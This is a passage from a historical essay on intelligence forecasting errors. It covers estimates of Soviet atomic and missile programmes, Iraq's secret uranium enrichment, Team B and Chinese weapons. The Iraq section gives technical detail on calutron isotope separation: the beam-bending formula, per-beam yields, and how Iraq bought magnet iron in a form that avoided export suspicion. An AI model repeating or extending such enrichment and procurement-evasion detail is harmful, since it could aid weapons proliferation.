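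Moltke assumed that Russia would complete its programme on time and without setbacks, although only months earlier the Kaiser had spoken of a Russia haunted by revolution. Nobody can check his forecast fairly, because the war began before the programme was finished. According to a memoir that Wohlforth cites in *The Perception of Power*, Russia's war minister later said that even with French support Russia would have remained inferior to Germany and Austria until 1917 or perhaps 1918. On that view, Russia and France would have stopped being the weaker side only around the date Moltke feared.

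Wohlforth also compared perceptions with the statistical indexes of power that political scientists use. One index gave Russia 18 percent of world power before the First World War. He thought 10 percent was closer to what leaders believed, but conceded that any such percentage is somewhat arbitrary. Scholars had used the index to argue that war was associated with evenly spread power in the twentieth century. Reassigning the 8 percentage points from Russia to Germany made power look much less evenly spread in 1914 and greatly weakened that finding.

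In *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, Tessman, Peltier and Higgins tried to turn such perceptions into a formula. Their model starts from standard capability scores and assumes that leaders keep an old estimate until a major crisis, usually a war, forces a new one. It also assumes that leaders revise their view of their own country more often than their view of others. They found that the model's results matched German diplomatic documents from 1871 to 1914 more closely than the raw scores did, especially on German anxiety about Russia's recovery. This supports the perceptual model, but the test covers only one country, and the researchers knew the history when they wrote the rules.

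### Reasons to wait

A government that sees a rival growing may have good reasons to wait. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein attributes such delay to leaders' time horizons. What a rising state will want in twenty years is uncertain, perhaps even to its own leaders, while trade and cooperation with it bring benefits now. Other threats may also be more immediate.

The arithmetic is the same as for ordering a military alert, except that the figures can change while the government waits. If confronting a rival today would mean a loss of 10 units, and waiting carries a 20 percent chance of losing 40 later, waiting is better because its expected loss is 8. If the chance later rises to 30 percent and the possible loss to 60, the expected loss becomes 18 and the government should act. Waiting therefore makes sense only if somebody keeps revising the figures. For a while, an outside observer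 could not distinguish a government that does this from one that repeats last year's decision without checking.

Private papers sometimes show whether ministers understood a trend. In 1901 Selborne wrote to the viceroy of India that the Americans could easily afford to build a navy larger than Britain's, and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. He understood the trend and chose to accommodate it, which fits Edelstein's explanation. The belief that Britain had reached the limit of taxation does not fit, because ministers had misjudged their own country's resources.

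## The Soviet atomic bomb and Iraq's enrichment programme: assuming a rival will take one's own path

British ministers around 1900 misjudged their own country's resources, but analysts who know their own country well can also go wrong by treating it as a model of the rival. This error is called mirror imaging, and its form depends on what they assume the two sides share. They may assume shared goals and conclude that a rival government will not want a weapon whose value they doubt. They may assume shared constraints and conclude that a shortage that would stop their own engineers must stop the rival's, as American policymakers assumed of Chinese AI developers short of compute. Or they may assume a shared technical route and look only for the equipment their own country would use. Speeches and budgets may reveal an unfamiliar goal, but evidence of an unfamiliar technical route is more likely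 to come from purchases, factories or defectors.

### Estimates of the Soviet bomb, 1946–1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and American intelligence then had to judge when the Soviet Union would have its own. The task fell mainly to the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's successive estimates.

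| Estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | – |
| December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The estimates became less accurate as they grew more precise. The office issued the last one in the table on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan five days later. An American weather aircraft detected radioactive traces over the North Pacific on 3 September, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, the office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date in a paper.

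The July 1948 figures come from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman from the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter. He called mid-1950 the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The test came about ten months before the first date and three years and ten months before the second. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the memorandum when they say the test came at least five years earlier than estimated, but it does not support that figure. Mid-1953 was five years after Hillenkoetter wrote, so they may have counted from the memorandum instead of from the test. *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019) puts the gap at one to four years.

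Giving two dates also made it easier to defend the estimate afterwards. In October 1949 Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest date. The chairman then read out the most probable date. In July 1948 that date was 60 months away, but the Soviet Union tested its bomb less than 14 months later.

### Why the date was wrong

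Hillenkoetter wrote that his analysts had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project their information into the future. They did this in the June 1947 report. They believed that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans had then needed 31 months to produce a bomb, so the analysts described January 1950, 31 months after June 1947, as the worst case.

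Steury concludes that American experience did not provide a valid timeline, but this calculation was off by only five months. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The error in the most probable date was much larger and came from assuming that the Soviet Union would be slower than the United States had been.

Western analysts expected the Soviet bomb to be delayed mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Washington and London bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. Analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and concluded that the shortage would cancel out any help from spies or captured German scientists. But low-grade ore was usable, and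 by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

The analysts did have indirect evidence. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, a step for which the Americans used magnesium. Shipping papers later showed three railway wagons of it bound for a uranium plant near Moscow. The quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough to exhaust the estimated Soviet reserves within four years. The analysts kept their estimate of the reserves and concluded that the programme was going badly, though they could have concluded instead that the estimate was too low.

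By July 1948 they had accepted that the reserves were larger, but this changed only the forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could make by 1955. The most probable date for the first bomb stayed at mid-1953.

A second reason was a low opinion of Soviet industry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb during the war, told Congress that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build one. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) shows that Groves had consulted the companies that built the American plants. The president of DuPont thought that copying its plutonium works would take at least four or five years, even with the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide thought that a plant like its gas diffusion works, which enriched uranium, would take at least ten years unless the Soviets obtained American knowledge. These men were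 estimating how long a rival would need to repeat the whole American effort. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the Soviets did not have to finish an enrichment plant before building it.

Espionage explains only part of the error. Burr writes that it saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two or three years before mid-1953. The office believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

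The importance of Stalin's interest is harder to measure. He had decided in 1945 to push for a bomb, and the security ministry ran the programme directly. Hillenkoetter reported in his 1948 memorandum that delays had greatly worried "the highest Soviet authority" the summer before. This was evidence of slow work, but also of a leader likely to commit more resources. American intelligence gave the Soviet bomb much less attention than Stalin did. None of the about 80 estimates that the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to it.

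Some American scientists had come much closer. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years. That September, 300 scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory advised against using the American timetable as a guide, because Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb would work. Houghton argues that such scientists had lost influence by calling for international control of atomic energy. Officials had some reason to be cautious about their forecasts, since a short one strengthened the case for international control. But officials could have checked the reasoning behind the forecasts separately from the policy.

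### Iraq's return to an old method

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors discovered a large secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), written by two of the inspectors, describes the programme's main method, electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient.

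Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope, or variety of the element, that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is almost identical chemically, so engineers have to separate the two by their slight difference in weight, as the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* explains. The electromagnetic machine, called a calutron, gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them into a beam and sends the beam through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of each atom into a curve of radius

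*r* = (1/*B*) × √(2*mV*/*q*)

where *B* is the strength of the field, *m* the mass of the atom, *V* the accelerating voltage and *q* the charge. Only the mass differs between the isotopes, so the heavier one follows a curve about 0.64 percent wider. With a radius of one metre, as in some Iraqi machines, the two beams are about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle, and separate collectors can catch them.

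The drawback is that a beam carries very little material. Iraq's production design called for each beam to run at 150 milliamps, 55 percent of the time. At that rate one beam carries about 45 grams of uranium-235 a year, while a bomb needs roughly 15 kilograms. A country therefore needs many beams, huge magnets and a great deal of electricity. Iraq planned 70 large separators at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which would have produced enough for one or two bombs a year if they had worked as designed.

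These disadvantages mattered less to Iraq than they had to the United States. Iraq had cheap electricity and hydroelectric capacity that stood idle much of the time. Its engineers could start from unclassified Manhattan Project data, and none of the materials, machine tools or electronics they needed for the separators was under export control. They ordered the iron for the magnets from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion and finished it in Iraq. They rejected gas diffusion partly because they expected the purchases it required to attract attention. Modern electronic controls let them run the machines for more of the time than the Americans could during the war.

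American analysts had judged electromagnetic enrichment by its performance in the 1940s and expected Iraq to use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium gas, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq was working on centrifuges too, but the analysts were wrong to treat the most likely route as the only one. During the Gulf War they identified Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. After an American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the site's largest building, reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment, which persuaded the Americans that the site was important. Inspectors understood its purpose only after a visit and the testimony of a defector who said he had worked on the project as an electrical engineer.

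Davis and Kay call the oversight a major intelligence error that international inspectors and independent experts also made. The oversight also had causes other than mirror imaging. Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected only the nuclear material that Iraq declared, and Washington had favoured Iraq in its war with Iran. The physicist André Gsponer disputes the claim that nobody foresaw the method. He says in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons. But he did not write his report until 1995, and Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had begun exploring the method in 1982.

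The discovery also encouraged exaggeration. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of that year if there had been no war. However, only eight separators were running at Tarmiya, and Iraq declared a total of about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, far below the 90 percent or more the plant was meant to reach. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, and did not know whether it could have got all 70 separators working properly. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but American forces found no evidence of them after the invasion. Analysts may have become too ready to believe in another hidden programme because they had missed so much before 1991.

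### Fear of a German bomb

During the Second World War, the same assumption had led Americans to overestimate Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic effort, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs would be ready. Houghton shows that this seemed reasonable because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and American scientists thought them six months to three years ahead. Germany also controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a plant in Norway that produced heavy water, a material useful in reactors, and rumours reached the United States that the Germans had achieved a chain reaction.

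That same month, however, the German uranium committee decided that separating isotopes was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors for powering ships. The physicist Werner Heisenberg later put German spending on nuclear research at about 5 million marks, compared with 200 or 300 million for rockets. Although the Americans had judged German science correctly, they had misjudged how much priority Germany would give to a bomb. Their fear grew as their own work succeeded, because each step they found feasible seemed feasible for Germany too.

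Overestimating Germany may still have been the safer error, since the fear helped to speed up the American programme. In 1944 an intelligence mission under Groves learned from captured documents that the Germans were far behind. Groves then reasoned that if Germany's strong industry could not build a bomb, weaker Soviet industry would need decades. But Germany had never made a full-scale attempt, so its failure was a poor guide to how long a determined government would take. In 1942 many American scientists thought a dictatorship could cut corners and concentrate its resources. After the war, some scientific leaders argued instead that Soviet rigidity would hold back a bomb, and they cited the German failure as evidence.

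### Sputnik: a surprise to the public

American intelligence did much better at forecasting the first satellite. A National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955 judged that the Soviet Union could put a simple satellite into orbit by 1958. Another, in March 1957, judged that it could do so before the end of that year, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October. The Soviet government had made the forecast easier by announcing in 1955 that it intended to launch satellites.

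The CIA's scientific analysts also considered that Soviet leaders might value launching the first satellite more than President Eisenhower did. In January 1956 they estimated that the Soviet Union could launch one in late 1956 or early 1957 if Moscow greatly valued the psychological advantage of being first and spared no expense. That date was too early, but the analysts had based it on a possible Soviet goal rather than on an American timetable. CIA officials had been urging an American satellite since 1954, partly for prestige. Eisenhower's administration nevertheless chose the navy's Vanguard project, which would not be ready before 1958, over an army proposal that promised a launch a year earlier.

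Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the shock of Sputnik to a widespread belief that the Soviet Union was backward. They count the launch as a strategic surprise, although their definition requires a surprised decision maker and Eisenhower had received repeated warnings. He stayed calm because he had expected it, but he had underestimated how strongly the public would react.

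## American estimates of Soviet missiles, 1957–1972

Sputnik upset the American public and distorted intelligence agencies' forecasts of Soviet missiles. From 1954 to March 1957 the agencies had expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union first tested such a missile in August 1957, shortly before it launched the satellite. By the following year the agencies had moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and were forecasting that a large force would soon follow. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, calls the reaction "somewhat panicked". The agencies continued to forecast the size of the force, usually every year, and could later count it using satellites. The table compares some of the forecasts with the number of launchers (the pads and silos that held the missiles).

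| Estimate issued | Forecast for | Launchers forecast | Launchers later counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 91 |
| October 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
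| October 1966 | Mid-1971 | 800–1,100 | About 1,450 |
| October 1967 | 1972 | 1,000–1,300 | 1,527 |
| November 1970 | 1972 | 1,565 | 1,527 |

The counts for 1961 and 1963 come from a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, and those for 1969 to 1971 come from Garthoff. The last count, for 1 October 1972, comes from the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). Garthoff's 858 for mid-1969 looks too low because he also gives nearly 700 for mid-1967, so the force would have grown by about 160 in two years and then by more than 500 in the next year. If the true figure was higher, the 1963 forecast missed by more than the table shows.

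### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles faster than the United States, a difference they called the missile gap. Analysts had little evidence either way because foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union and American U-2 spy planes photographed only part of it. The U-2 flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot one plane down. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. But the first model, the SS-6, was a poor weapon because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and it needed enormous support facilities. Soviet leaders deployed four and waited for a better model.

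Analysts filled gaps in their information with assumptions about Soviet aims and with American figures. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) cites the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found that analysts often settled doubtful points by analogy with the United States. For example, they extrapolated from the capacity of American industry to predict that the Soviet Union would produce 500 missiles a year.

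The figure of 500 had also appeared in an earlier scare about bombers. In the mid-1950s Air Force analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about that many long-range bombers, partly because American planners thought an attack on the United States would take that number. The analysts assumed that the factory built the planes in batches of ten. CIA economists checked the tail numbers in photographs and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so each batch had only five planes. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast. According to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan in Bird and Bird's collection, Air Force Intelligence then kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

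By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on how many launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The Air Force expected 700, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The estimate included 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force had an interest in a high figure because it could argue for more American bombers and missiles if the Soviet force was large. But even the Army and Navy forecast was more than twice the actual total of 91.

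Some evidence suggested that the Soviet force was not large. In November 1958 an expert panel expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but when it met again in August there had been only 15. CIA, Army and Navy analysts took a long break in testing as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force thought it meant the missile was finished and already in the field. CIA analysts also calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of work on that scale, so in this case the American analogy correctly suggested a smaller force.

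The failure to find missiles could not settle the argument while large areas of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, down from their June estimate of 50 to 100.

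### The underestimates of the 1960s

Satellites could photograph silos under construction, so forecasts for the next year or two became fairly accurate. For later years, analysts had to forecast silos that nobody had started to dig, so they relied on their view of what Soviet leaders wanted. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) judged that the Soviet Union wanted an effective deterrent and did not appear to be trying to match the American number of missiles and bombers. It also judged that the Soviet Union would have great difficulty paying for a larger force as well as missile defences and a space programme. The 1964 edition added that Soviet leaders knew the United States would detect an attempt to match it and would respond in kind.

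Recent events seemed to support this view. The Soviet Union had interrupted its deployment of missiles in 1962, and in 1964 analysts saw another pause between one generation and the next. They thought the force could reach 700 launchers by mid-1970 only if the Soviet Union began rapidly deploying a new, small missile in about 1967. Something like this happened, but on a much larger scale than they had imagined, and the small SS-11 alone eventually accounted for 1,030 launchers.

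Soviet policy may also have changed after the forecast. Khrushchev fell from power on 14 October 1964, six days after the date on that year's estimate. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes how his successors tried to end his restraint on military spending. In 1972 analysts explained the build-up as an attempt to reach at least rough parity with the United States, an aim close to the one they had dismissed in 1963 and 1964. Soviet leaders may not yet have made some of the decisions behind it in 1964, so that year's forecast is easier to excuse than the one of October 1967, when nearly 700 launchers were in service and the number was rising rapidly.

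### Albert Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist and the husband of Roberta Wohlstetter, publicised these errors in two articles in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He took 51 predictions about Soviet strategic forces from two defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress and compared them with the later numbers. The low end of the predicted range never exceeded the actual number, the middle exceeded it twice, and the high end exceeded it nine times. Many critics of military spending believed instead that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet strength and so drove an arms race.

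The national estimates of the same period could fall well short of later counts. The midpoint of the 1964 range, 550 launchers, was 40 percent of the number counted in 1970, and the midpoint of the 1967 range was 75 percent of the number counted in 1972.

The 51 predictions Wohlstetter studied were not independent tests, because they covered the same few weapons year after year, and one wrong assumption about Soviet aims could explain most of the errors. They also began after belief in the missile gap had collapsed. A similar study of the years from 1957 to 1961 would have found mostly overestimates of intercontinental missiles.

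In 1979 George Kistiakowsky, formerly President Eisenhower's science adviser, argued against Wohlstetter in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet threat had very seldom turned out greater than the estimated "worst case". This is wrong for intercontinental launchers, because the later count was above the top of the range in all five forecasts that the table gives for 1963 to 1967. Even the Air Force's dissenting forecast in 1964, of 600 to 900 launchers for mid-1970, was far too low. Kistiakowsky conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated silo construction for several years.

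Garthoff's argument is stronger for other weapons. He reports that estimates in the late 1960s raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet launchers for shooting down incoming missiles. The Soviet Union built one missile defense system, around Moscow, and later accepted a limit of 100 launchers.

Wohlstetter's choice of evidence is still in dispute. In Arms Control Today's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Gregory Jones, who had worked with Wohlstetter, defends the articles as an attempt to base policy on facts instead of prejudice. Paul S. Warnke responds that Wohlstetter chose missile numbers and ignored officials' overestimates of accuracy and of missiles with several warheads. Jones may be right about Wohlstetter's purpose, but the predictions show only that officials underestimated the number of missiles, not that they underestimated the Soviet threat as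 a whole.

According to the CIA's own history of the period, the underestimates of the 1960s were about as large, in launchers, as the earlier overestimates, but were a far smaller share of the Soviet force. For some pairs of forecasts, the errors in launchers were nearly equal. The middle of the February 1960 range for mid-1963 was 309 launchers too high, and the middle of the October 1963 range for mid-1969 was 308 too low. But the 1964 forecast was 821 too low.

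The second part is right, though percentages exaggerate the difference, because a forecast can be thousands of percent too high but never more than 100 percent too low. The February 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was 340 percent above the actual force, and the 1964 forecast for 1970 was 60 percent below it. Ratios measure both kinds of error on the same scale. The 1960 forecast was 4.4 times the actual number, and the actual number in 1970 was 2.5 times the 1964 forecast.

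### Why a serial estimate lags

In October 1964 analysts forecast 400 to 700 Soviet launchers for mid-1970 and noted that they had previously forecast the same range for mid-1969. The recent pause in deployment was a reason to push the date back a year. But they also reported that the Soviet Union was testing two new missiles and had begun building single silos that could withstand a nearby explosion. This evidence could have justified a higher range, or at least a wider one.

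The way agencies produce a serial estimate encourages this kind of anchoring. Drafters can repeat last year's figure without much argument, but to change it they need evidence that will persuade the other agencies, and evidence about a distant year is seldom that strong. Suppose last year's forecast was 500 launchers, and new photographs convince one agency that the right number is 900. Two others want to wait for a clearer pattern, so the agencies settle on 600. Next year the drafters start from 600, and the first agency has to argue for 900 again. Readers see the forecast rise gradually over several editions, although the photographs arrived all at once.

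The need for agreement can also keep out bad forecasts. In June 1961 the Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 1,450 launchers in mid-1966, a number it did not reach until 1971. The other agencies refused to adopt the figure, so the Air Force had to put it in a footnote.

### Testing the revisions

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus described what has become a standard test of whether forecasters use their evidence efficiently. It applies to repeated forecasts of one fixed outcome, such as the number of launchers in mid-1970. If each forecast uses all the available evidence, the forecaster will revise it only in response to news. Past revisions can't predict news, so they shouldn't predict the next revision either. If upward revisions usually follow upward revisions, a reader could improve a forecast that has just been raised by raising it further.

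Conservative updating produces just such a pattern. Suppose that forecasters close only a fraction *a* of the gap between their last figure and the figure that the evidence supports. Then:

new revision = (1 − *a*) × old revision + *a* × news

If *a* is 0.5 and one piece of news justifies an increase of 200, the forecasters will raise their figure by 100, then 50, then 25, and so on. If *a* is 1, they will add all 200 at once, and the next revision will depend only on later news. Nordhaus's test works even before anyone knows the outcome, whereas Edwards relied on knowing the right answer to his problems to measure conservatism.

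Three series of Soviet estimates allow a rough version of the test. The table uses the middle of each range.

| Quantity | Successive estimates | Direction of revisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental launchers in mid-1961, estimated from February 1960 to September 1961 | 170, 75, 18 | Down, down | 4 |
| Peak number of medium- and intermediate-range launchers, estimated from 1960 to 1963 | 250, 288, 400, 600, 725 | Up, up, up, up | 709 |
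| Intercontinental launchers several years ahead, estimated from 1963 to 1968 | 550 for mid-1969; 550, then 650, for mid-1970; 750, 1,000, 1,250 and 1,300 for 1975 to 1978 | Down, up, up, up, up | 1,371 in 1970; 1,601 in 1975 |

The first revision in the last row counts as downward because analysts expected the same number of launchers a year later than before. The first row omits the August 1960 estimate because the agencies did not agree on a figure.

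Across the three series, eight revisions followed an earlier one, and seven of them went in the same direction as the one before. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, seven or more out of eight would match about 3.5 percent of the time. The result suggests that analysts revised their estimates too little each time, both downward and upward. They were slow to abandon the belief in a missile gap and then slow to recognise the Soviet build-up.

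This is weak evidence. The three series come from the same agencies, which used many of the same photographs and assumptions, so the eight comparisons are not independent. Historians also tend to write about forecasts that went badly wrong, so a complete set might contain more reversals. In the last row, the target date changed between editions, which departs from Nordhaus's test, but the effect is small. In 1965 analysts expected the middle of their range to rise by only about 20 launchers a year in the early 1970s, and in the next edition they raised it by 250.

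Efficient forecasters can also revise repeatedly in one direction. If they see a small chance of a crash programme, they should lower their forecast slightly each month that none appears, and raise it sharply if one does. That could explain part of the decline in the first row.

In the second row, the revisions grew from about 38 to 113 and then 200 launchers before falling to 125. The increases must have come from new evidence, because analysts slowly absorbing one old piece of news would have made smaller and smaller revisions. Satellites did keep finding more sites. Garthoff attributes the low forecasts mainly to mirror imaging. The Americans cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and regarded missiles aimed at Europe as secondary. Soviet leaders, with American nuclear forces close to their borders, did not consider those missiles secondary.

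A firmer result would require dozens of revisions to estimates of fixed targets, and few intelligence series are long enough. The Pentagon's figures for Chinese warheads are a more recent series to examine.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s the low forecasts had weakened confidence in how the agencies wrote estimates. In 1973 the CIA's director, William Colby, abolished the office that drafted them. An article published by the Wilson Center attributes the change partly to pressure from policymakers who wanted estimates closer to their policy needs. In 1976, at the urging of a presidential advisory board, the CIA let outside experts examine the same intelligence as its own analysts. These outsiders became known as Team B. Their panels studied Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives, and the panel on objectives wrote the best-known report.

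Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) accused the official estimators of mirror imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders shared the general American view of nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. This was a reasonable criticism of the 1960s forecasts, which depended on a guess about how large a deterrent Soviet leaders would consider sufficient. The panel also said that the estimators judged each weapons programme separately and dismissed each as indecisive, so they missed the cumulative build-up. Garthoff's account partly supports this complaint. After Colby's reorganisation, separate officers covered the Soviet Union, strategic weapons and conventional forces, and none of them was responsible for the whole.

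The panel was correcting a mistake that the agencies had already begun to correct. By 1970 the agencies' forecast for 1972 was slightly too high, and the panel acknowledged that the estimates of the previous two years had been more realistic. Its review of old estimates started in 1962, so, like Wohlstetter's, it left out the missile gap.

Team B also replaced the estimators' assumption about Soviet aims with a more alarming one. It concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority in every branch of the armed forces and seemed to believe they could fight and win a nuclear war. It described these aims "without trying to assess their chances of success", though a government needs to know both to plan its defences. The panel suggested that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States in those years, and it never had the advantage many Americans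 feared.

That fear concerned the accuracy of Soviet missiles. In the late 1970s participants in the American debate often assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. They called this danger a "window of vulnerability". Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), concluded that the United States had seriously overestimated the capabilities of the Soviet force and that the window never existed. Even after such an attack, American submarines, bombers and surviving missiles could have destroyed most of the Soviet economy.

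Garthoff calls this alarm a second missile gap and traces it partly to the low forecasts of 1963 to 1968. Those forecasts led officials to reconsider Soviet aims and worry more about the missiles already in place. The missiles' accuracy was also much harder to judge than their number. In 1972 the agencies could count launchers from photographs, but they had to infer the accuracy of the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, from indirect evidence about its guidance system. Their estimates of its typical miss distance in tests ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 nautical miles.

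## China's military growth and the missile silos found in 2021

American forecasts of Soviet missiles were far too high in the late 1950s and far too low in the 1960s. American commanders have mostly complained that forecasts about China were too low, starting with those for conventional weapons. Admiral Robert Willard, the new head of US Pacific Command, told reporters in Seoul in October 2009 that for a decade or so China had exceeded most American intelligence estimates of its forces "every year", according to AFP's *China's military buildup shows need for US dialogue* (2009). The Washington Times' *China estimate war* (2009) reported that a senior intelligence official did not dispute the remark. In January 2011 Vice Admiral David Dorsett, the head of US Navy intelligence, told journalists that "we have been pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon Chinese weapons would be ready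 for use.

Dorsett took much of this back within the hour. A reporter asked whether China's new stealth fighter belonged to the same pattern (Defense Writers Group, 2011). Dorsett answered that analysts had been right about "an awful lot" and had underestimated "a handful of things", but he was not yet convinced that they had underestimated the fighter. Neither admiral listed the forecasts he had in mind, so outsiders can check the complaint only against public forecasts by officials and private analysts.

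### Three weapons, forecast and actual

*Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson, 2012), a staff study for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, collects many of these forecasts. The table compares some of them with what happened.

| Weapon | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan-class submarine | 2003: the Pentagon expected a 2010 fleet of three other classes | China launched the first one in 2004 and had four in service by 2010 |
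| DF-21D anti-ship ballistic missile | 2009: a private analyst expected it to be usable in 2012 | Willard called it usable in December 2010 |
| J-20 stealth fighter, first flight | 2012 | January 2011 |
| J-20 stealth fighter, entry into service | Made in 1997: 2015. Made in 2009: 2020. Made in 2010: about 2018 | Late 2016 |

The submarine is the clearest example of a development that American analysts missed. They apparently did not know it existed until a photograph of the finished vessel appeared on the Chinese internet.

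It is harder to judge whether the DF-21D, a land-based missile meant to hit aircraft carriers, came early. US naval intelligence had publicly discussed China's interest in such a weapon since 2004, but officials never published a date for it. The forecast of 2012 came from Mark Stokes of the Project 2049 Institute, who wrote in the same study that China was aiming for a rudimentary version by the end of 2010. Dorsett admitted that five years earlier he would not have expected the Chinese to be so far along. But "initial operational capability", the milestone Willard announced, is loosely defined. China had fired the missile over land but never at a moving ship, and in July 2011 the chief of the Chinese general staff said it was still in development. If the milestone is a successful test against a ship at sea, the missile was not early.

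Forecasts of when the J-20 would enter service became less accurate before they improved. In 1997 the Office of Naval Intelligence expected it in 2015. *China Didn't Get the Memo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that by April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates was citing intelligence that Russia would have a comparable fighter in 2016 and China would have one in 2020. The J-20 entered service in late 2016 (Newdick, 2026, *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*). The 1997 forecast was therefore wrong by a year or two, and the 2009 forecast by more than three.

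Gates had a reason to prefer the later date. He was defending his decision to stop buying the F-22, an American stealth fighter. He told airmen in Alaska in June 2009 that China would have no such aircraft in 2020 and "a few hundred" in 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Six weeks later, in a Chicago speech that Inside Defense quoted, he lowered the 2025 figure to "a handful". The following year he asked whether it was really a dire threat that in 2020 the United States would have only 20 times as many advanced stealth fighters as China, a line that the Washington Examiner's *ChiCom Surprise* took as a concession. He had earlier projected that the United States would have nearly 1,100 in 2020, so the ratio implied about 55 for China.

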